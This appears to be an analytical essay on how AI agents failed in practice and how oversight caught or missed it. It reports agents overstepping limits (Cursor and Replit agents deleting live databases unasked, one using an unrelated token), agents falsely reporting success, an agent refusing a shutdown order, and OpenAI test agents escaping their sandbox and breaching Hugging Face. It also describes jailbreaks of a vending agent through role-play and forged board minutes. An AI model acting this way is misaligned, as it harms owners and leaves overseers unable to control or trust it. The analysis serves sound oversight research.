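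Pointing out an error to an agent may not change its behaviour for long. An employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and later announced the end of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The employee's correction had not changed its instructions or tools.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have visited the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then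 recorded a meeting at which security said it had been modified to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but Claudius repeated the explanation to staff and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode, though the invented meeting seems to have helped end it.

### The repairs of phase two

Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on a thin harness, and suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too ready to agree to requests. For phase two, it switched the model to Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rebuilt much of the harness with Andon. Claudius now had customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers, a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item, and payment links to collect money before ordering. It still had to go through a person for every purchase because it could not pay suppliers itself.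 New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other branded goods. A third, "Seymour Cash", became chief executive, responsible for setting targets and approving financial decisions.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business opened machines in New York and London. After the chief executive arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved.

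These figures overstate the chief executive's success, because refunds tripled and store credits doubled over the same period. If an item costs the shop 12 dollars and sells for 20, a 25% discount still leaves a profit of 3 dollars, but refunding a customer who keeps the item loses the shop 12. A shop that counted only its discounts would miss that the problem had partly moved to refunds, which are more expensive. The chief executive refused over a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved roughly eight out of every nine. Anthropic concedes that the business may have started making money in spite of the chief executive.

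### Why the supervisor shared the shopkeeper's faults

The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks this is why it had many of the same blind spots. The probability that a bad decision gets past both agents is

P(both fail) = P(shopkeeper fails) × P(supervisor fails, given that the shopkeeper failed)

Suppose Claudius makes 100 unwise offers, and its supervisor misses 20% of unwise offers in general. If the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, about 20 of the offers get through. But these 100 are the very offers that appealed to a model with a habit of pleasing people. They will probably appeal to a second copy of that model too, which might pass 80 or 90 of them. The supervisor's average record says little about how it will do on the cases its subordinate has already got wrong. (The eight in nine above is not a direct measure of this, since some of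 the lenient requests were presumably reasonable.)

Both agents also had gaps in legal judgement. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence", until more forceful instructions eventually stopped them.

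The explanation is persuasive, but Anthropic does not report trying a different model as chief executive. Another company's model might have done no better, since most companies also train their models to be helpful. The supervisor did have some value, since it turned down more than a hundred requests.

### Why procedures helped more

Anthropic ranks requiring Claudius to follow set procedures among its most effective changes. In phase one, Claudius would immediately quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, it had to research both first. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

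A procedure of this kind brings in the supplier's price, a fact from outside the model, whereas the chief executive could offer only a second opinion from the same source. The procedure also applies to every order, so Claudius didn't need to notice when it was being too generous. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that when medical agents each handle a few tasks in a standard workflow, their decisions follow a predictable path, which makes it easier to find faults and enforce rules. Narrow roles may also explain why Clothius worked out better than the chief executive. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to a clear division of labour, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

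Still, Claudius followed its procedures because they were in its instructions. A customer could try to talk it out of following them, so they were weaker than a limit built into a tool.

### What Project Vend can't settle

Nobody can tell how much each repair contributed. Anthropic kept changing the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months. Andon bought a laser-etching machine, which made it easier to profit from tungsten cubes. The staff who bought from Claudius also grew tired of pressing it for deals, and that alone would have reduced the number of discounts.

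To separate the effects of the model, the tools and the instructions, the experimenters would have needed eight shops with similar customers, one for each combination of old and new. Without them, it's unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 alone would have made the original shop profitable, in which case the owner could have ignored the harness and waited for a better model. Sonnet 3.7 might also have managed with a better harness, if the procedures accounted for most of the improvement. The experiment also can't compare continuous oversight with one-time deployment, because nobody left a copy of the shop running unchanged.

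The first version of Claudius lost money and did not reliably learn from its mistakes. A much-altered version did better, with what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support". This included physical work, such as stacking shelves, and stepping in when Claudius went wrong. For example, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer at 10 dollars an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, it accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how a group of colleagues had voted. It then seems to have confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the post. The people running the project had to take back control.

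### The Wall Street Journal trial

Anthropic's staff were colleagues of the people running the experiment, but in November 2025 Claudius was deployed in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists tried to break it.

The first version used Sonnet 3.7 and kept to its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Then a reporter, Katherine Long, took more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all. The newspaper's head of data journalism cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

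After a week the newsroom got the improved version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive. For a while it turned down requests for lower prices. Long then produced a forged document saying the business existed to bring joy to the newspaper's staff, along with minutes of a board meeting that had suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed them on, the chief executive eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

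The Wall Street Journal reports two mitigating points from the companies. Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its rules as instructions and conversations filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The head of Anthropic's testing team said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones ordinary customers use. The journalists were also unusually persistent and had no reason to want the shop to survive.

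Still, the second round shows that a good first week proves little. The new version resisted the old kind of pressure, so Long tried another. The supervisor was little help, partly because it received the false information through the agent it was supervising. Simple checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have stopped both giveaways, since a forged board decision would not have affected it. A one-time deployment could have included this limit from the start. But the limit wouldn't have stopped Claudius from buying the PlayStation. Preventing that would have required a separate spending rule or a person to refuse the purchase.

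### Andon's claim about the vending machine

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune in June 2026 that the vending machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it became a bit boring. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." A Blockworks newsletter reports that Andon Labs similarly thinks running vending machines has become too easy for the models.

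Petersson may be right about the machine, which by then had newer models and had been through a year of repairs. But he gave Fortune no figures from a similar machine with a human manager. His company also has an interest in the answer, since the start-up investor Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Discussing Vendo's muddled conference orders in the same interview, he said the agent does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask it for a hundred things in parallel.

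Vendo resisted deception better than Claudius had. An editor sent it a forged letter on hotel notepaper, naming senior Fortune staff, with instructions to treat a request as official, and it refused. It had already turned down requests for firearms and marijuana. These refusals are encouraging but not quite comparable with the newsroom trial, where Long had weeks to persuade the agent and wanted only free snacks.

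Vendo also refused when a member of Fortune's staff told it to shut down and hand control to a person. If the staff member had no authority over it, the refusal was correct, and Claudius's chief executive should have been just as firm when the forged minutes arrived. But refusing the same order from its owner would be a serious problem. The shop's stop button should therefore work outside the model, so the agent never has to judge who is pressing it.

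### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon moved on to larger businesses. It put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease, and gave it $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, it also made mistakes with work schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which Andon's founders thought unlikely. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes a shop with empty windows, no price tags and an unusually large number of candles.

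Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a visiting SFGate reporter, who wrote that by September the money was down to 60,000 dollars and sales were far below the fees for running the model. Luna had used up 40,000 dollars in about five months. At that rate, the remaining money would last another seven or eight months, but the lease had more than two years left. The rate may fall, since some of the money presumably went toward opening the shop.

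In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten its own policy on lateness and needed a reminder. Many managers would have dismissed someone with that record, probably sooner, but the lapse is worrying because it meant staff could not count on Luna to apply the rule consistently. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except as marketing for Andon. If he is right, a loss matters less to Andon than it would to an ordinary shopkeeper, and the shop's accounts are a poorer guide to what an agent could do for someone who needed the money.

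The other business is a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, with human baristas making the coffee. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It did less well at running the café day to day. Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) put sales at a little over $5,700 in the first weeks, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of about $21,000. Andon hoped much of the spending was a one-off cost of opening.

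Mona's orders included 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon, who suggested that Mona forgets old orders once they leave its context window. That would explain the gloves, but probably not all the odd purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account, in which Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff warned that they would probably explode. A longer memory would not have fixed either decision. Mona needed more information about kitchens, or a procedure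 that checked each order against the menu and the equipment.

Workers at these businesses quietly correct the agents, although Lukas Petersson describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers. The baristas stopped the egg experiment and put Mona's stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. A clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off. Both businesses would presumably have done worse if nobody had been there to ignore the bad instructions.

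Both were still losing money in the autumn. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a September post by Andon, reports that the company blames high rents and wages, sees improvement with each new model and expects profits eventually. The post announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand businesses over to agents. According to the summary, Andon accepts that large numbers of neglected autonomous businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first.

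The latest figures from Stockholm are poor. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the takings. Plenty of new cafés with human managers also lose money, and Andon has no human-run café on the same street for comparison, so the losses don't show that Mona is worse than a human manager. They fit Petersson's view that agents do better in simpler businesses. They also leave little money to pay someone to supervise the agent.

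## What have agents done in ordinary use when nobody was checking?

The people who watched Claudius run its shop expected trouble and kept records of it. But most agents work for people who are busy with something else, and outsiders learn of a failure only if the owner complains in public or a journalist hears about it. The evidence from ordinary use is therefore patchy, consisting mainly of a few well-documented accidents, many poorly documented ones, and an unusual study in which researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail.

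### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to track bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Railway, which hosted the database, replied through an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts can be combined into one sequence of events, though press retellings sometimes differ from both.

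1. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details didn't match.
3. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database.
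4. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
5. The token also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out at once. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.
6. The volume held the live data. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

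On Saturday morning, firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

Crane published his post before he knew whether the data could be recovered. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway keeps its own copies at another site in case of a disaster such as the loss of a data centre. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. PocketOS therefore had a few days of disruption instead of permanently losing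 three months of records.

Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to be wrong that every token had full access, but a narrower one might not have prevented the deletion. The restrictions Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, and he mentions none that would let it change domains but not delete storage. If PocketOS used this token for the domains of its live service, even a restricted version would have needed access to the live environment, and could presumably have deleted the live volume.

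### Where a limit, an approval or a backup would have helped

| Step | What would have changed the outcome | Does it need a person at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a login problem | A rule that it stops and asks | Yes, to answer |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | No powerful tokens in files it can read | No |
| The token can delete storage | A token that can only manage domains | No |
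| It sends the deletion command | Approval by a person before any deletion | Yes, to read the request |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | A delay during which the customer can undo the deletion | Yes, but only within the delay |
| The backups disappear too | A recent copy elsewhere that PocketOS can restore itself | No |

Three of the six measures work without anyone watching, and the two companies could have put them in place before the agent first ran. The case is therefore weaker evidence for continuous oversight than it first appears. If a company had given the same agent a harmless token and kept a separate backup, it could have deployed the agent once and lost very little.

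The command took effect in seconds, so a person watching the agent probably could not have interrupted it in time, and the same would be true of a refund. That person might have become suspicious earlier, when the agent began searching for a token.

Step-by-step approval had a better chance of preventing the deletion. Crane doesn't describe the approval settings he was using, but the command contained the word "volumeDelete", which should have made most readers stop. But it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A tired engineer who made the same guess would have approved the command. An approval prompt would have been much more useful if it had shown that the volume held live customer data. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent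 by text message.

Of the six, delay may give the most benefit for the effort. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used did not. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough.

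### Ordinary faults and missing oversight

Some of what went wrong had little to do with agents, because Railway's interface was dangerous for people too. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume and lost live data. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer describes this as their own mistake, and a Railway employee replies that the command deletes immediately and permanently. When the same thing happened to PocketOS, Railway's chief executive told Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

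Some users blamed Crane. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether Railway would change its design, and another user replied that people who don't leave a live key in a random file should be fine. That advice is sound, but it doesn't excuse the rest of the design, because a company with several engineers will sooner or later leave a key somewhere.

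The agent's own choices also contributed. It took on a destructive repair that nobody had requested and searched for access that nobody had given it for the job. A human engineer could do both, but most would probably ask a colleague before using an unfamiliar key to delete a disk. Abdelwahab argues that what agents do is less closely tied to what people ask. He also points out that Railway had built safer routes for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and that this agent bypassed them. Those routes can't protect a customer whose files still contain a key to the old one.

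The lack of oversight therefore explains why nobody stopped the deletion, but the ordinary faults let one bad command do so much damage. I give the ordinary faults more weight here because fixing them would also have helped the customer of 13 April.

### The agent's written explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken, starting with one against guessing. He presents the list as a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a fluent explanation whether or not it is accurate. Parts of the list can be checked against the log, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before acting.

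One of the rules it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so on a strict reading the rule did not cover this case. Whoever wrote the rule had anticipated a different accident. Crane concludes that instructions are advisory and that enforcement has to come from the systems an agent connects to. A refund ceiling should be built into the tool instead of written in the prompt for the same reason.

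### The Replit deletion and the television edit

In a similar accident in July 2025, an agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application. The agent was made by Replit, a company that lets people program by describing what they want. Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced an automatic separation between test and live databases.

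Lemkin was paying much closer attention than Crane seems to have been, since he talked with the agent day after day. But no software enforced his instruction not to change anything. His supervision was useful after the deletion, when he didn't accept the agent's claim that the data was gone.

The third case may not involve an agent at all. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. According to the summary of that report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the production company had given an agent access to the server, and many hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about any AI involvement. The next day, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* in Tom's Hardware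 repeated the claim, which rested on Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, and also reported TV4's answer that the cause was "the human factor".

Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the series again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an AI deleted it. A broadcaster isn't a neutral judge of its own supplier, and an outsider can't inspect the server. Still, a named executive and an investigation are stronger evidence than anonymous sources, so the case shouldn't be on a list of agent failures unless better evidence appears.

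### Two weeks of trying to make agents fail

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for failures. In February 2026 they ran six agents on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other tools. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account and a Discord chat account. It could run commands on its computer without restriction and edit its own memory and instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also message it.

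Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and the team encouraged them to try to break things. The paper describes eleven main case studies, most of them failures, and five more in which the agents mostly resisted these attempts.

In the first case, a researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear option". After she confirmed twice, Ash wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. He had to reinstall the agent's email by hand.

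Ash requested approval before acting, but from the wrong person. Step-by-step approval protects an owner only if the software can identify who is entitled to approve. If a refund agent asks the customer to approve a refund, for example, there is a person in the loop, but that person's approval does not protect the shop.

The fourth case study concerns jobs that never end. A researcher asked Ash to write the time into a file and keep checking whether the file was out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and announced that the set-up was complete. In another test, a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to answer each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers charge for models. That would cost only 60 cents at 10 dollars per million tokens, but it is worrying that a short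 request turned into a permanent process on somebody else's computer.

The experiment began when the owner of two agents mistook their exchange of messages for an endless loop and shut one of them down. A person had actually been prompting them every few messages. The mistake shows that someone watching agents talk can misjudge what is driving the conversation.

People with no authority over an agent also manipulated it into handing over private emails or following orders that seemed to come from its owner. In one case, a researcher used Ash's real mistake of publishing people's names to pressure it into one concession after another, until it agreed to leave the server. Its owner then told it to stay, and it agreed immediately. This is a small piece of evidence that an owner who is present can end such an episode quickly, though by then Ash had spent over an hour committing itself to leave.

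In a revised version of the study, Shapira and colleagues describe telling an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered. They first told it to devise a way of tracking its replies and, after several days of revision, restricted it to unread messages. This failure may be more informative about ordinary use than more dramatic ones, because nobody was attacking the agent.

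### When the report and the system disagree

Shapira and colleagues found that agents frequently reported reaching goals they had not reached, as Ash did when it claimed the secret was gone, or made promises they couldn't keep. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it. It also told a researcher that it had removed his name from its memory. It had removed the name from its files, but the name was still in the conversation it was reading from.

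Such reports weaken supervision from a distance, because a busy owner often reads the agent's summary and nothing else. Let f be the share of tasks that fail, and q the share of failed tasks that the agent reports as successes. Suppose it always reports real successes correctly. Then the chance that a task has failed, given a report of success, is

P(failed | reported success) = fq / (1 − f + fq)

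In an invented example, a refund agent handles 1,000 complaints and fails on 50 of them (f = 0.05). If it reports 40 of the 50 failures as successes (q = 0.8), the shop receives 990 reports of success, of which 40 are false. The formula gives this share as about 4%. The manager already knew that 5% of cases went wrong, so she learns almost nothing from a report of success, and she sees only the ten failures that the agent reports. If the agent had misreported five of its failures (q = 0.1), about 0.5% of its reports of success would be false, and reading the reports would be a reasonable way to supervise it. The study didn't measure q for any agent.

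A false report can also cause further errors, as Vendo's false notes about its purchases did. If the agent writes "refund sent" in the customer's file, staff may turn her away when she asks again, and another agent may close the case.

The remedy is to check the system itself. Ash's owner learned the truth by opening the mailbox, and Lemkin by trying to restore his data. A shop can have ordinary software compare the agent's reported refunds with the payment company's records every night. Refunds are easy to check because a payment either appears in the records or doesn't. A request such as "make sure nobody can find this email" is harder to check because somebody first has to list every place a copy might be. A true report can also leave out a problem. Ash really had set up the two background programs, and its message would have alarmed nobody. The owner could find out that they would run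 forever only by looking at what was running on the machine.

Checking the system can mislead people too. Railway's screen showed PocketOS's backups as unavailable when Railway still had the data.

### What the study can and can't support

Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses in agents, and one successful attempt was enough to prove that a weakness existed. They didn't try to estimate how often agents fail, and they didn't record every failed attempt. For example, several researchers tried to impersonate an owner without success before one found a way. The share of their case studies that ended badly therefore can't be used to estimate the share of conversations that would.

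The agents also had unusually weak protection. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they let untrusted people write to the agents directly, which OpenClaw's makers advise against. They also gave the agents wider access than the default settings allow. People do ignore security advice in real life, so the set-up is plausible, but a failure seen in it may not occur when someone follows the instructions.

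These agents were not left entirely alone, since people started most of their actions and the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work by themselves. The study had no closely supervised group facing the same tasks and the same troublemakers, so it can't show how many of the failures supervision would have prevented.

The study also includes five cases of resistance. In one, an agent refused more than fourteen variations of a trick based on false claims of authority. In another, an agent warned a second agent about a researcher's suspicious requests, and the two agreed to be more careful. Both models in the study are now several releases old, and newer ones may resist more. Even so, the study shows that agents with wide access and many correspondents can fail in the ways it documents.

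### Incidents without a denominator

Stories like Crane's keep appearing. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, writes that a new story of AI getting something wrong seems to appear every week. Judging how risky agents are also requires knowing how much work they did in that week.

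If agents carry out n jobs in a year, a share r of them go badly wrong, and a share s of those failures reach the press, then the expected number of stories is

R = n × r × s, so r = R / (n × s)

Suppose the press reports 50 genuine cases in a year. If agents did 10 million jobs and one failure in ten became public, about one job in 20,000 went badly wrong. If they did 10 billion jobs and half the failures became public, the figure is one in 100 million. The 50 stories are consistent with either rate, and nobody outside the companies knows how many jobs agents did or what share of failures became public. Stories can also become more common while agents become safer. If the number of jobs quadruples and the number of stories only doubles, the failure rate has halved, provided the press reports the same share of failures.

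The number of stories is unreliable. It is too low because owners have reasons to keep quiet about a lost database, but careless retelling also inflates it. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, presents the Swedish case as another deletion by an AI agent, although the subheading gives TV4's explanation of human error. He also says the PocketOS agent wiped out a company by deleting its code, but the agent had deleted data, which Railway had recovered nearly six months before the article. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports the recovery but wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

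Accident lists compiled by people with a grievance have the same weakness. Crane names several earlier accidents with Cursor, including one in which an agent kept running commands after a user had typed an instruction not to run anything. These examples show that his accident wasn't the first, but he has no figures for the jobs that Cursor finished without trouble.

Counts from security companies are not rates either. Their customers aren't a random sample of agent users, and some may have bought protection because they had already had an incident. One company may count an attack that its software blocked, while another counts only actual losses. Surveys that ask firms whether they have had any incident with an agent can be more misleading still. If each agent has a 1% chance of an incident in a year, and incidents are independent, a firm with 100 agents has a chance of

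1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of at least one. A headline that most firms have had an incident could therefore describe agents that nearly all worked properly. It could also describe agents that failed every day, since a survey of this kind counts a firm once however many incidents it had.

Even a reliable failure rate would need to be compared with the rate for people doing the same work, since people also delete the wrong volume. AI laboratories can count failures more reliably than a newspaper reader can, because they can search their own agents' logs. Hosting companies could also help. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, so it could measure the share of requested deletions that its customers undo. To compare agents with people, it would first have to tell their requests apart, but its interface treated the command that deleted PocketOS's database like one from any other program with a valid token.

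## How long did it take AI labs to notice what their own agents had done?

AI labs can search their own agents' logs, but in 2026 some of the largest labs found serious incidents in them only weeks or months after they happened. OpenAI gave the most detailed account. Its staff saw warning signs in late May, almost two months before the company discovered that its agents had attacked another firm.

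### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated test environment and entered outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the outage did not learn of the board |
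| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity on the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service | The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it, and began repairs |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running again | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
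| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face |

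OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face almost by accident. When its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials they had found, they learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

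Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert, according to Dubach, a blogger who drew on Hugging Face's own report. CTech, a technology news site, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained it, contacted the FBI and gone public. OpenAI has said that the Reuters report contains inaccuracies, without specifying them, but its own dates also show that Hugging Face went public before the alert.

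The alert on 19 July concerned new activity inside OpenAI's own systems, where the agents had carried on, and not the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so they might well have traced the attack to OpenAI.

That alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff first tried to stop the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. The delay also mattered because by 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and they later took administrator control of a group of research machines. At 17:34, one agent solved the task that OpenAI had actually set.

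### Why the early signs did not stop the tests

People at OpenAI noticed the agents' behaviour in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, all before the attack. This case fits Manheim and Homewood's point that oversight prevents failures only if it leads to control.

Part of the trouble was that knowledge of the agents' activity was spread across different people. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or what communication between agents might mean. But another team had seen an agent using the board more than a month earlier, and the on-call staff of 27 June had traced their alert to agents using it. OpenAI has not explained why this knowledge did not reach the leaders.

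OpenAI also doesn't give a reason for the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. Staff may have thought the alert was explained once they had traced it to a hacking test, since such a test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. But tracing the activity to the test didn't show that the agents had permission for it.

By 5 July the evidence was much stronger, because staff had found that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff treated this mainly as a fault in the service. They blocked the route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials, told the software's maker about the flaw and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. These were sensible repairs, but the same kinds of agents then went back to the same test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were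 among those 198. The agents still had a reason to look for a way round the test, and they found another way within about a day of the restart.

I put more weight on the restart than on the missed alert in June. Staff on 27 June had to interpret an ambiguous signal, while those who restarted the tests knew that agents had gained administrator access. Keeping the tests off would only have caused a delay.

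IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also criticizes OpenAI's incident response, along with its monitoring and governance. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

The public account of who knew what comes from OpenAI alone, and outsiders have not checked it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), summarising their findings, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and that 700 joined the attack. The inquiry did not cover the warnings in May and June or the outage. OpenAI volunteered some embarrassing details, which makes its account more believable, and it is still reviewing its response.

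### What OpenAI says would have helped

OpenAI already used automated monitors, which read an agent's actions and written reasoning, on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in this incident. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been at least nine days before the alert that staff eventually acted on.

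This estimate was made in hindsight, after OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. Suppose a fraudster gets refunds from the shop's agent with a certain phrase, and the shop then adds the phrase to its filter. The new filter would have caught him, but that is little evidence that it would catch the next fraudster. A fairer test would use the monitors as they were in early July, or run the current ones on incidents not used to improve them.

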